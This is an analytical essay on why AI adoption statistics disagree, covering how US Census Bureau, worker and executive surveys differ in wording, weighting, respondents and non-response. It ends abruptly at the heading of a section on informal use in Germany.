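# How Firm-Level Statistics Can Mismeasure the Spread of AI

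## What AI adoption statistics count, and how far they disagree

An AI adoption rate is the share of a population (firms, workers or jobs) counted as using artificial intelligence in a given period. Economists want these rates because AI's effect on output and jobs depends partly on how many people use it at work, and how much. Sources differ in the population they cover, the period they ask about and what they count as "using AI", and their results differ a great deal.

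Published AI adoption rates for 2026 range from about a fifth to nearly nine in ten. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites both extremes. The US Census Bureau found that 19.8% of American businesses used AI in the two weeks to 3 May. Of the 1,719 people in 97 countries whom the consultancy McKinsey surveyed in May and June, nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. More than half of US businesses paid for an AI product or service in September, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Benaich argues that a gap between such figures is not evidence that any of them is wrong, since each describes a different population. That is a sensible starting assumption, but it does not hold for at least one pair of American surveys.

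### Three surveys and who answers them

The Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) is the U.S. Census Bureau's fortnightly survey of businesses with paid staff. *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) describes its design. Every year the Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses and splits it into six panels of about 200,000. Each panel gets the questionnaire once every twelve weeks. Participation is voluntary, and around 20,000 businesses responded in each round at the end of 2025. The sample leaves out farms, railways, religious organisations, private households and government. Most of the 24 questions concern topics such as demand and hiring. The Bureau also asks whether the business used AI in the last two weeks and whether it expects to use it in the next six months. Since November 2025 the question has covered AI in any business function;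 before that, it covered only AI used in producing goods or services.

The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) is a quarterly online survey of people rather than firms, covering US adults aged 18 to 64. Since August 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have used it to ask about generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. Between 5,000 and 6,000 people usually answer. The main question for employed respondents is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" It specifies no time period and doesn't mention the employer, so a worker who uses a personal account on a personal phone can truthfully answer yes.

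The third instrument, the Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), is a monthly survey of US business executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. In November 2025 the Atlanta Fed asked them about their firm's use of seven kinds of technology and received 1,032 answers. The seven included text generation with large language models (the systems behind chatbots), robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning to process data or images.

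*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve Board, compares the results of all three at the end of 2025.

| Survey | Date | What the rate describes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | December 2025 | Share of firms that use AI | 18% |
| RPS | November 2025 | Share of workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| SBU | November 2025 | Share of employees whose firm uses language models | 54% |
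| SBU | November 2025 | Share of employees whose firm uses any of the listed kinds of AI | 78% |

Estimates already varied widely when fewer people used AI. Leland Crane, Michael Green and Paul Soto (2025), whose review Allen extended, examined 16 surveys and found that estimates of AI use at work ranged from about 5% to 40% as of mid-2024.

The surveys have since come to disagree about direction as well. The national BTOS rate rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in the fortnight to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. It was 25.0% in the fortnight to 1 November, by which time an executive order had led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question. Over roughly the same months, the RPS rate rose and then fell back to about where it began. *Generative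 Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a series published by Bick, Blandin and Deming, shows the share of workers using generative AI rising from 40.7% in the last quarter of 2025 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The share then fell to 40.5% in August, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which carries the same survey.

Sampling error alone probably does not explain that drop of almost five points, since a random sample of 4,000 workers would give each figure a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. But the RPS is an online survey that its designers have to weight to resemble the population, and a change in who took part could have produced one odd wave. Other worker surveys give conflicting results. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that use at work is still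 rising towards half of workers in Gallup's polling but falling in a survey by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues.

### Whether people use AI, and how much

"Adoption" can refer to whether a person or firm uses AI at all, which economists call the extensive margin, or to how much they use it, the intensive margin. All four rates in Allen's comparison concern the extensive margin. On that measure, a plumbing firm whose owner once asked a chatbot to reword an advert and a bank that screens every transaction with machine learning each count as one firm using AI.

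The RPS is the most useful of the three surveys here because Bick and his colleagues also ask how often people use generative AI. In November 2025, 40.7% of workers used it for their job, 35.2% had done so at least once in the previous week, and 12% had done so daily. The same survey therefore gives an adoption rate of 40.7% or 12%, depending on how often someone must use AI to count as a user.

The gap between any use and weekly use depends on how broadly a survey defines use. Gallup polled 23,717 employees in February 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026) reports that half used AI in their role at some point in the year, but only 28% used it daily or weekly. That means fewer than six in ten of Gallup's users reach weekly use, compared with nearly nine in ten people in the RPS who say they use generative AI and had used it in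 the past week. This is probably because Gallup's broadest category includes people who tried AI a few times in a year, whereas people asked "do you use" it tend to say no unless they use it habitually. If so, Gallup's half and the RPS's two-fifths are less comparable than they look.

Hours of use give a better idea of AI's economic weight than adoption rates do. According to the Harvard tracker, workers spent 5.3% of all working hours using generative AI in August 2026. If users work about as long as everybody else, this figure equals the adoption rate of 40.5% multiplied by the share of their working time that users spend using generative AI. That share is therefore about 13%, or a little over five hours in a 40-hour week for the average user. This average can hide a small group of very heavy users and a large group who barely use the tools.

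The share of workers who use AI and the share of work hours it assists can also grow at different rates. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of workers who had used generative AI in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of work hours assisted by it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. The share of workers therefore grew by 39% and the share of hours by 54%. New users account for most of the extra hours, and the rest came from people using the tools more.

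*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In a later round of executive responses, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab collects from seven countries for May to July 2026, a net 4% of firms expect to move from no AI to some AI over the next three years. If those executives are right, the adoption rate measured this way is close to its ceiling, and most further growth will happen inside firms that already count as users, where a yes-or-no question cannot detect it.

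### Counting firms or counting employees

A firm-weighted rate counts every firm equally, while an employment-weighted rate counts each firm in proportion to its number of employees. The published BTOS rate is firm-weighted, so a retailer with shops in forty states counts once in the national total, as does a corner shop. The Census Bureau does weight the answers to make up for states, industries and size groups that reply less often, but the aim is to represent businesses rather than workers.

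The choice matters because firms vary so much in size. By Allen's figures, 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, and they provide 26.6% of employment. The 0.9% of firms with 250 or more employees provide 56.2%. Large firms also report more AI use. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the Bureau's rates of AI use by firm size over the six surveys up to 4 October 2026. The four classes below 50 employees had rates between 21.1% and 23.8%, with a simple average of 22.6%. Above that, the rate rose with each size class, reaching 40.7% among the largest firms.

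Weighting each class's rate by its share of firms gives a different national figure from weighting it by its share of employment. The last two columns show how many percentage points each class adds to each national figure, calculated before rounding.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | BTOS rate, autumn 2026 | Adds to firm-weighted rate | Adds to employment-weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
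| 1–49 | 95.0% | 26.6% | 22.6% | 21.4 | 6.0 |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% | 0.4 | 22.9 |
| All firms | 100% | 100% | | 23.0 | 34.2 |

The same survey answers thus put AI use at about 23% of firms or about 34% of employment. The first figure is close to the Bureau's national rate, which averaged 23.3% over those six surveys. Firms with 250 or more employees make up less than 1% of firms, so they hardly affect the first figure, but they account for two-thirds of the second.

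The 34% is probably too low, because the calculation assumes that a firm with 300 employees is as likely to use AI as one with 300,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, makes the same conversion for November 2025 to January 2026 and finds a rate of 18% of firms, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. In Willison's series, firms with 250 or more employees had the highest rate of any size class, and it averaged only around 30% in those months, so weighting the class rates by employment could not give more than that. The 32% therefore suggests that the largest firms in that class use AI more than the class as a whole.

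Weighting can also change the trend. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that firms with 20 or more staff were more likely to use AI in May 2026 than in December 2025, while smaller firms showed no significant change. An employment-weighted series would have shown faster growth in those months than the headline rate, which depends mostly on small firms.

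A rough check using the working paper's figures suggests that weighting explains less of the disagreement between the surveys than Allen suggests. Allen thinks differences in samples and units of analysis are likely the biggest cause, and the Atlanta Fed does sample large firms heavily. Firms with 250 or more employees made up 27.4% of the SBU's respondents and 2.2% of the BTOS's. But switching the BTOS to employment weights raises its rate from 18% to 32%, which closes only 14 of the 60 points between it and the SBU's 78%. Weighting matters even less within the SBU, where the rate is still 69.4% when every firm counts equally. Most of the gap must have other causes, such as the SBU's long list of technologies, the seniority of the people who answer, or their idea of what is worth reporting.

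The comparison with the RPS is more awkward because, if both surveys covered the same workforce and meant the same thing by use, the employment-weighted rate for firms could not be lower than the rate for workers. Suppose 300 people in a firm of 1,000 use AI for their work. They add 300 to a count of workers who use AI, but the firm adds 1,000 to a count of employees whose firm uses AI, and would do so even if it had only one user. Allen uses this rule to explain why the SBU's figure for language models (54%) is higher than the RPS's figure for generative AI (41%).

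The BTOS figures do not fit the rule. The employment-weighted BTOS rate was 32% when the RPS rate for workers was 41%, even though the BTOS covers all AI and the RPS only generative AI. Part of the gap comes from differences in period and coverage. The BTOS question covers two weeks, so the weekly RPS rate of 35.2% is a closer match than the 41%, and the RPS can include government workers, whom the BTOS leaves out. Adjusting for these differences might make the two rates equal, but that would still be implausible, because it would mean that everyone in an AI-using firm uses AI and no one elsewhere does. If half the employees of AI-using firms used it, a worker rate of 35% would require 70% of employees to work in such firms. It is hard to avoid the conclusion that either workers report a good deal of AI use that their firms do not report to the Census Bureau, or the RPS overstates workers'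 use.

### How miscounting changes levels and growth

A simple formula describes what either kind of mistake does to a published rate:

reported rate = *s* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

Here *s* is the share of real users whom the survey counts as users, and *f* is the share of non-users whom it counts by mistake. A perfect survey would have *s* = 1 and *f* = 0. In a business survey, *s* falls below 1 when respondents do not know that their colleagues use AI, and *f* rises above 0 when executives say yes because their firm has announced an AI project that nobody has started. The "true rate" depends on what counts as use, so two surveys with different definitions have different true rates as well as different errors.

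In the simplest case, *f* = 0 and *s* = 0.6, so the survey misses four in ten users and counts no non-users as users. That value of *s* is plausible. If the SBU's 54% for language models were exactly right, the BTOS's employment-weighted 32% would imply an *s* of at most 0.59. It would be lower still if some firms that don't use language models use the other kinds of AI that the BTOS also covers.

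Suppose the true rate rises from 30% to 40% and the survey shows a rise from 18% to 24%. Both survey figures are far too low, but the growth rate is correct. Both rates rise by a third, because a constant *s* cancels out when one figure is divided by the other. The survey still understates the change in percentage points, showing a gain of six instead of ten.

If *s* also rises to 0.8 over the same period, perhaps because respondents have become better informed or more willing to answer yes, the reported rate goes from 18% to 32%. Reported adoption then grows by 78%, while real use grows by only 33%, because the share of users counted also grows by a third (4/3 × 4/3 = 16/9). If *s* instead fell from 0.6 to 0.45, the survey would show 18% at both dates, and an observer would conclude that adoption had stalled.

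| True rate | Share of users counted (*s*) | Reported rate | Reported growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% → 40% | 0.6 → 0.6 | 18% → 24% | 33% |
| 30% → 40% | 0.6 → 0.8 | 18% → 32% | 78% |
| 30% → 40% | 0.6 → 0.45 | 18% → 18% | 0% |

An undercount that stays the same therefore has little effect on estimates of AI's proportional growth, but it seriously distorts estimates that multiply the level of adoption by output per user. An undercount that shrinks or grows distorts both, and readers can't distinguish it from a real change in use with the published series alone.

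False positives distort growth as well as the level, even when the false-positive rate *f* is constant. If a survey catches 60% of users (*s* = 0.6) and wrongly counts 5% of non-users (*f* = 0.05), a true rise from 30% to 40% is measured as a rise from 21.5% to 27%, or growth of 26% instead of 33%. The effect is largest when users are scarce, because there are more non-users to miscount. If a survey catches 90% of users and wrongly counts 5% of non-users, its figure is about 9% when the true rate is 5%, and slightly more than half of the "users" it counts are mistakes. When the true rate is 60%, the survey's figure is 56%. Measured adoption would therefore grow about sixfold while true adoption grew twelvefold. The errors balance where the true rate equals *f* / (*f* + 1 − *s*), or one third in this example. With the same error rates, the survey overstates adoption below that point and understates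 it above.

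## How question wording, respondents and non-response move the rate

The measured adoption rate for the same businesses can vary widely depending on what the question covers, who answers it and which firms reply. The BTOS provides unusually good evidence about the effect of wording because the Census Bureau has changed the survey's AI question twice since introducing it in September 2023.

| Collected | What the question covers | Rates |
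|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to early October 2025 | AI "in producing goods or services" | 3.7%, rising to about 10% |
| 17 November 2025 to 18 October 2026 | AI "in any of its business functions" | 17.3%, rising to 24.6% |
| From 19 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

### The November 2025 rewording

The original question was deliberately narrow. It focused on production, which the U.S. Census Bureau contrasts with simple tasks such as drafting emails. On that definition, the rate rose from 3.7% at the start to about 10% by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026).

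Some respondents did not read the U.S. Census Bureau's AI question as the Bureau intended. Statistical agencies check for this with cognitive tests, in which an interviewer goes through a questionnaire with a respondent and discusses how they understood it. The Bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025) records that two rounds of these tests ended on 20 June 2025, while the Bureau was preparing a longer set of questions called the AI supplement. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's reasons for also changing the regular question. Some respondents thought it did not apply to them because they did not see their business as a producer of goods or services. Others first answered no, but conversation showed that they used AI for hiring, accounting, project management or research, or had it inside software they already used.

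Ramp, a payments company that publishes a rival adoption index, had an interest in the official figure being wrong, but the Bureau's interviews support its main complaint. The interviews also suggest that the new wording will still miss some AI users, because respondents who do not realise that their accounting software contains AI will answer no to either version.

The U.S. Census Bureau first used the new wording in the round that began on 17 November 2025, and the rate in that round was 17.3%. Very little of the jump from 10% can be real growth. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted a trend to the old series and found that it had been rising by 4.4 percentage points a year since August 2024. At that pace, the rate would have risen by less than one point in the eight weeks between the start of the last old round and the start of the first new one.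 The Bureau also kept the same sample and weighting methods across the break. The AI supplement also started in that round, but the rate stayed well above 10% when the supplement ended in February.

Improving the question created a break in the series. An economist at the Bureau told Ramp that they had opposed the change because it would no longer be possible to track adoption from 2023. A reader who ignores the break and compares 3.7% with the 24.6% of early October 2026 will conclude that adoption grew 6.6-fold in three years. Multiplying the growth within each series instead (2.7 times under the old wording and 1.4 times under the new) gives an increase of about 3.8-fold. This method assumes that production use and all other use grow at the same rate, which nobody has established.

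A single conversion factor cannot repair the series either. The rewording multiplied the national rate by about 1.7, but by Willison's figures the rate among firms with 250 or more employees rose by a factor of 2.5, from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% by February 2026. Multiplying the old series by 1.7 would therefore give a rate for large firms that is far too low. The Bureau could have avoided most of this problem by giving each wording to half of the respondents for a few rounds. With 10,000 answers to each version, even one round would have measured the difference to within about a percentage point.

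### What Europe's question predicts for the US

The old wording had also produced an odd result, in which surveys of workers showed more AI use in the US than in Europe while surveys of firms showed less. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) tries to explain this difference. Its five authors include Bick, Blandin and Deming, who run the RPS.

The European figures come from a firm survey that Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates in 32 countries. Respondents see a list of eight technologies, such as speech recognition and machine learning, and say whether their firm uses any of them for any purpose. They also say what the firm uses AI for. Among EU firms that use AI, 35% use it for marketing and sales, 31% for organising business processes, 23% for accounting and controlling, and about 21% for production. Across European countries, the share of firms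 using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it for production.

Bick and his colleagues used this relationship to estimate what the Census Bureau would have found if it had asked the European question. In the first quarter of 2025, about 7% of American firms reported using AI to produce goods or services, compared with an EU average of about 4%. Only Austria and Sweden had higher rates than the US. Based on the European pattern, they estimated that 34% of American firms used AI for some purpose, about the same as in the Netherlands. For October 2025, when the American production rate had reached 10%, they estimated 45.4%.

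A few weeks later, the Bureau's new question came close to testing this prediction and produced a rate of 17%. Broadening the question multiplied the rate by 1.7 instead of by four or five, leaving 28 points unexplained. The St. Louis Fed researchers rule out Eurostat's exclusion of firms with fewer than ten employees as the reason, because excluding those firms from the BTOS makes little difference. They think the list of technologies matters more, since seeing "speech recognition" on a list may remind a respondent of a tool that a general question about AI would not. The Bureau's own AI supplements, which have more detailed questions, do produce higher rates.

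A list effect would have to be very large to account for 28 points, though. Americans had only one question for reporting AI use, so some of them probably said yes to "producing goods or services" when they used AI for marketing or administration. European respondents can report each purpose separately, so they have no reason to count office uses as production. If so, the American 10% already included a good deal of office use, and multiplying it by the European ratio counts that use twice. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 52% of AI-using American businesses in the 2025–26 supplement used it for sales and marketing, while production was among the least common functions.

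The authors conclude that the disconnect between worker and firm surveys was "mostly illusory", which is fair for the headline numbers. The old BTOS rate of 10% was 25 points below the 35.2% of workers who used generative AI weekly in November 2025. The new wording adds about seven points to the BTOS rate and employment weighting adds about 15 more, bringing it to 32%.

But the firm rate should still be well above the worker rate, because not everybody in an AI-using firm uses AI. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a telephone survey of 3,500 British businesses for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found that an average of 30% of staff used AI in firms that had adopted it. If that share also held in US firms of all sizes, the firms' answers would imply that only about 10% of American workers used AI (30% of 32%). Even if the share were twice as high, the figure would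 be only 19%. This is a rough check, because the British average is from early 2025 and counts small firms as heavily as large ones, but the shortfall from the worker rate is large. Wording and weighting explain why the published rates looked so far apart, but not why workers report more use than their firms' answers imply.

### From "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence"

The Bureau reworded the question a second time for reasons unrelated to measurement. Willison reports that Executive Order 14434 led to the change, which took effect with the collection that began on 19 October 2026. The Bureau now asks businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)".

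The examples also changed, from technologies (machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition) to business uses, including data analysis, marketing, coding, customer service, forecasting and pricing. The two changes could move the rate in opposite directions. A respondent who uses a chatbot to write adverts may hesitate to call it superintelligence, while one who had never thought of sales forecasting as AI may now recognise it in the list.

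In Kent Applied's figures, the rate fell by 0.4 points in the first round with the new name. That is not good evidence of an effect, because successive rounds go to different panels of businesses. A better comparison is with the round twelve weeks earlier, when the same panel last received the questionnaire. On that basis, the rate rose by 2.4 points (from 21.8% to 24.2%) in the first panel to see the new name and by 2.6 points (from 22.4% to 25.0%) in the second. The average twelve-week gain in the six rounds before the change was 2.5 points.

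So the new name seems to have made almost no difference, or the new examples cancelled out its effect. The comparison is imperfect because the six earlier gains span the Bureau's yearly change of sample, and with about 20,000 responses a round, an effect of half a point would be indistinguishable from noise. But there was clearly no change as large as the one in November 2025.

Figures for single industries are easier to misread. In health care and social assistance, the rate rose from 24.8% to 27.6% in one round, then fell to 24.6% in the next, when the wording changed. The fall is more likely due to the 27.6% being unusually high than to a strong reaction to the new name.

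### Who answers for a firm

One person has to answer for the whole business. The Census Bureau sends each sampled business a letter or email with a link and an access code, and in practice anyone with the code can answer. That person probably knows who uses ChatGPT in a firm of four people, but in a firm of 4,000 they cannot know what every team does, although they may know about purchased software and the projects management has announced. They also have to decide what "this business" means, because the question does not specify whether the business has used AI if one employee summarised a report with a personal account.

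Some respondents say they don't know whether their business uses AI. In the survey for the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses said they had used AI and 63.0% said they had not, according to Kent Applied. The remaining 9.4% presumably chose "do not know". The Bureau divides the yes answers by all answers to the question, so these businesses lower the published rate as if they had said no. The sector's rate would be 30.5% if they used AI as often as the others, and 37.0% if they all used it.

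A respondent who is unaware of AI use elsewhere in the firm can confidently answer "no" instead of "do not know", and these mistaken answers may be a more serious problem than the "do not know" answers. They should be most common in large firms, where more goes on that a respondent may not know about, so they would lower the employment-weighted rate much more than the firm-weighted one.

Asking someone more senior does not necessarily solve this. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed senior executives, who know their firm's strategy and spending and so should be able to report a company-wide licence. They are less likely to know whether anyone uses it, and they may count a pilot project as adoption.

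The British government chose a different kind of respondent for its 2025 survey. Interviewers asked for the person responsible for technology, then used a screening question to check that this person knew what technology the business used. That ought to reduce ignorance of official tools, but DSIT acknowledges that its approach gives no insight into "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without approval.

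Respondents also differ in what they understand by AI. In follow-up interviews for the same survey, most organisations described it as something that improves efficiency and automates routine tasks. That description would also fit a spreadsheet macro, so it could produce false positives. Other businesses, including some in construction and agriculture, struggled to see how AI could apply to their work. In the 2025 survey, 51% of businesses regarded AI as not relevant to them, and respondents who hold that view are unlikely to check whether their firm's software includes it.

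This makes the latest British figures hard to interpret. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is based on interviews with 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026. Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, reports that the share using AI rose from 16% to 32% in a year. Over the same period, the share that called AI irrelevant to them fell from 51% to 38%.

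With about 3,500 interviews in each year, a change of 16 points is too large to be explained by chance. Many firms must have started using AI, and they would naturally stop calling it irrelevant. But some may only have started to recognise AI they already had. Suppose, for illustration, that the survey counted half of all AI-using firms in 2025 and three-quarters in 2026. True adoption would then have risen from 32% to 43%, an increase of a third instead of a doubling. Asking a sample of firms which software they use, and then checking which products contain AI, would help show how much of the rise is real.

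### Firms that do not answer

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the Bureau collected answers to the 2025–26 BTOS supplement from about 117,000 of the 1.2 million businesses sampled, a response rate of around 10%. The British survey of 2025 had a response rate of 9%, with 3,500 interviews from 38,983 businesses called.

A low response rate does not in itself make a result wrong. If the firms that reply use AI as often as the firms that don't, 117,000 answers are more than enough. The trouble starts when AI users are more or less likely to respond than other firms. The effect is easiest to see in odds, which here means the number of users divided by the number of non-users:

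reported odds = true odds × (response rate of users ÷ response rate of non-users)

Suppose that a quarter of firms really use AI and that 10% of all firms respond.

| Response rate of AI users | Response rate of non-users | Reported adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0% | 10.7% | 20% |
| 10.0% | 10.0% | 25% |
| 12.0% | 9.3% | 30% |

A difference of less than three percentage points in willingness to respond can therefore move the rate by five points in either direction, and no one could detect that difference from the completed questionnaires.

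The U.S. Census Bureau adjusts for non-response only by state, sector and three size classes (up to four employees, five to 19, and 20 or more). Within each group, the firms that reply represent those that don't. If a group of small accountancy practices contains some that automate everything and some that still work on paper, the adjustment cannot correct for one kind replying less often than the other. The Bureau warns that its published standard errors "do not measure any systematic biases", and that measuring such errors precisely would take special experiments or independent data.

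Non-response could plausibly bias the published rate in either direction. After a panel's first round, the Bureau sends invitations only by email, and everybody has to respond online. Businesses that rarely use computers are therefore more likely to drop out, and they are probably less likely to use AI, so the rate would be too high. But fast-growing firms may be keen on AI and too busy to fill in a voluntary form, which would make the rate too low.

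The subject of a survey can also put people off responding. When British researchers tested their questionnaire on 20 businesses, some felt it was not relevant to them because the introduction mentioned AI and they did not use it. The researchers rewrote the introduction to refer to advances in technology, and found in a pilot that this helped participation. A survey presented as being about AI may therefore lose non-users and overstate adoption. This is less of a risk for the regular BTOS, where AI is a small part of a general questionnaire, than for the AI supplement, which the Bureau expected to take 20 minutes to complete.

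Non-response in Britain seems to come mostly from failure to reach people rather than from refusal. In DSIT's 2025 survey, 7% of the businesses refused, while in 54% of cases the interviewers never directly reached the respondent they wanted. Most of these people can't have been avoiding a conversation about AI, so the survey's subject is less likely to have caused a large bias. The rate could still be wrong if businesses that are hard to reach by telephone use AI more or less than others.

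Without a follow-up study of non-respondents, researchers cannot know the size or direction of non-response bias. The bias probably distorts trends less than levels. If AI users were always three-quarters as likely to respond as other firms, true growth from 25% to 35% would appear as growth from 20% to about 29%, an increase of 44% instead of 40%.

### Noise that looks like a slowdown

In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of BTOS data titled *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*. According to Willison, the line for firms with 250 or more employees peaked at around 14% in July and fell to about 12% in August. Many readers would take that as a sign that big companies were giving up on AI.

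The line is based on far fewer answers than the national rate. Firms of this size make up about 2.2% of BTOS respondents, or about 440 firms in a round of 20,000 responses. If they were a simple random sample, a rate of 13% would have a margin of error of about three points either way. Apollo reduced the noise by plotting an average of the latest six surveys, which has a margin of about 1.3 points. The Bureau's weights probably make both margins somewhat wider. A fall of two points is near the limit of what chance alone could produce, and the chart had seven lines, one for each size class, any of which might have dipped.

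Averaging also makes noise look much more like a trend. Each point on the line shares five of its six surveys with the point before it. If one round happens to come out six points too low, the average drops by a point and stays down for twelve weeks. Two or three low rounds in a row produce a smooth downward slope, even though the unaveraged figures are jagged.

The fall in Apollo's line may also reflect a change of sample. The Bureau replaces its whole sample once a year, and it did so on 14 July 2025, in the same month that the line peaked. From then on, each new average included fewer firms from the old sample and more from the new one. If the new large firms, or those that chose to respond, used AI a little less than their predecessors, the line would have fallen without any company changing its behaviour.

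A change of sample may also have affected the apparent acceleration Poleg found in the national series. In Poleg's model, growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year at about 25 August 2024, shortly after the Bureau switched to a new sample on 12 August. The timing could be a coincidence, and Poleg describes the break as exploratory because the date came from fitting the model. But a model made of two joined straight lines can turn a small one-off jump into a change of slope.

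Later data make a lasting decline among large firms very unlikely. Under the any-function wording, the six-survey average of their AI use rate rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. Those figures come from a different question, so they cannot rule out a brief dip in the use of AI for production in the summer of 2025.

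## AI use that employers do not know about

A popular explanation for the remaining gap between worker surveys and firm surveys is shadow AI, where employees use chatbots without telling anyone, so the person who answers for the firm honestly says it doesn't use AI. This certainly happens, but whether it is common enough to explain the gap depends on where an employee's use goes unreported between the employee and the firm's survey answer.

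### How an employee's use reaches a firm's answer

Suppose a hospital clerk uses ChatGPT on her phone to reword letters to patients. Five things have to happen before the hospital's survey answer reflects this:

1. Somebody recognises the tool as AI.
2. Somebody in management learns that the clerk uses it.
3. The information reaches the person who fills in the survey.
4. That person regards the clerk's use as use by the hospital.
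5. The use falls within the period and activities that the question covers.

When the clerk answers a survey herself, only the first and last conditions matter. Worker surveys therefore pick up AI use that firm surveys miss because the second, third or fourth condition isn't met. Only a failure of the second condition means that the employer doesn't know about the use.

| Kind of use | Who knows of it | Where a firm survey may lose it |
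|---|---|---|
| Tool that the employer provides | Management and the IT department | The respondent works elsewhere in the firm |
| Personal account that a manager tolerates | The manager and close colleagues | The respondent does not count it as the firm's use |
| Personal account that management is unaware of | The employee | Nobody can report it |
| AI inside ordinary software | Often nobody | Nobody recognises it as AI |

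Many people use AI for work through personal accounts. Ipsos (2026) polled 2,021 American adults in March 2026 and asked about payment among the 373 who had used AI at least as much for work as privately in the past week. Half had used only a personal subscription or no subscription, 33% had used a service that their employer paid for or provided, and 11% had used both.

The true share on personal accounts is probably higher, because the question left out people who used AI for work but mostly for private purposes, and they tend to be on free accounts. According to Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), which analyses the same poll, 38% of employed people on free versions used AI at least as much for work as privately, compared with 76% of those with a subscription from their employer.

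An employer may know that an employee uses a personal account, and a manager may even have suggested it. Evidence on secrecy is more limited. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites the best-known figures, which come from a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 61% of employees who used AI had avoided revealing when they had used it and 44% had used it in ways that broke their organisation's policies. Neither figure measures how many employers are unaware that their staff use AI. The 61% would include somebody who once passed off a chatbot's paragraph as their own, even if their employer pays for the chatbot, and the 44% would include somebody who pasted a confidential file into an approved tool.

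Workers can also use AI inside ordinary software without realising it. In the Ipsos poll, 61% of people who said they had used Microsoft's Copilot in the past week had reached it through another Microsoft product, such as Word or Excel. People who didn't realise they had used AI would answer no in a worker survey, and their firm's respondent might well do the same. Unrecognised AI use therefore lowers the rates in both worker and firm surveys, and does little to explain why one is higher than the other.

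### Two Census surveys of the same workplaces

The 2025–26 BTOS supplement measures a firm's own use of AI separately from use by its workers. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, while workers used it for work-related tasks in 23%. Weighted by employment, the rates were 32% and 41%. Some firms reported worker use without using AI in any business function, and others reported the reverse.

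The two rates imply that at least 5% of firms have worker use alone. The share would be 5% if every firm with AI in a business function also had workers using it. Some firms have AI in a function but no worker use, so the true share must be higher. If 3% of firms were in that position, for example, 8% would have worker use alone. Firms with worker use alone account for at least 9% of employees.

Respondents in this group knew that colleagues used AI, so concealment does not explain why they did not report it as use in a business function. If both questions covered the same period, the omission happened at the fourth step, when the respondent decided what counts as the firm's use. Some of these firms may have supplied the tools.

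The 23% is also a minimum for the share of firms where any worker uses AI, since respondents can't report informal use they don't know about.

A comparison with the Bureau's household survey suggests which uses respondents overlook. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that, in March 2026, 55% of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks. The most common task was searching for information or technical help (37% of all workers), followed by writing and generating ideas (32% each). About two-thirds of the workers who used AI therefore used it to search, and somewhat fewer used it to write.

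The BTOS respondents described a different pattern. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that, among firms whose respondents knew that workers were using generative AI, 85% had workers using it for writing or editing but only 50% for searching. A firm counts towards a task if even one worker uses AI for it, so firm rates should generally be at least as high as those for individual users, yet the rate for searching is lower. This may be partly because the household question covers any past use and all kinds of AI, but visibility probably matters too, since colleagues are more likely to see a drafted letter than a search.

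The household survey also makes it less likely that the gap comes from a flaw in the RPS. Of the workers who had used AI in their jobs, 70% had done so in the previous week. They made up 38.5% of all workers, very close to the RPS's weekly rate of 39.2% for the second quarter of 2026. The Bureau gave these workers the same examples of AI that it gave businesses at the time, so its description of AI can't explain the gap either, although the list of 11 tasks may have helped some workers remember using it.

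### Informal use in Germany

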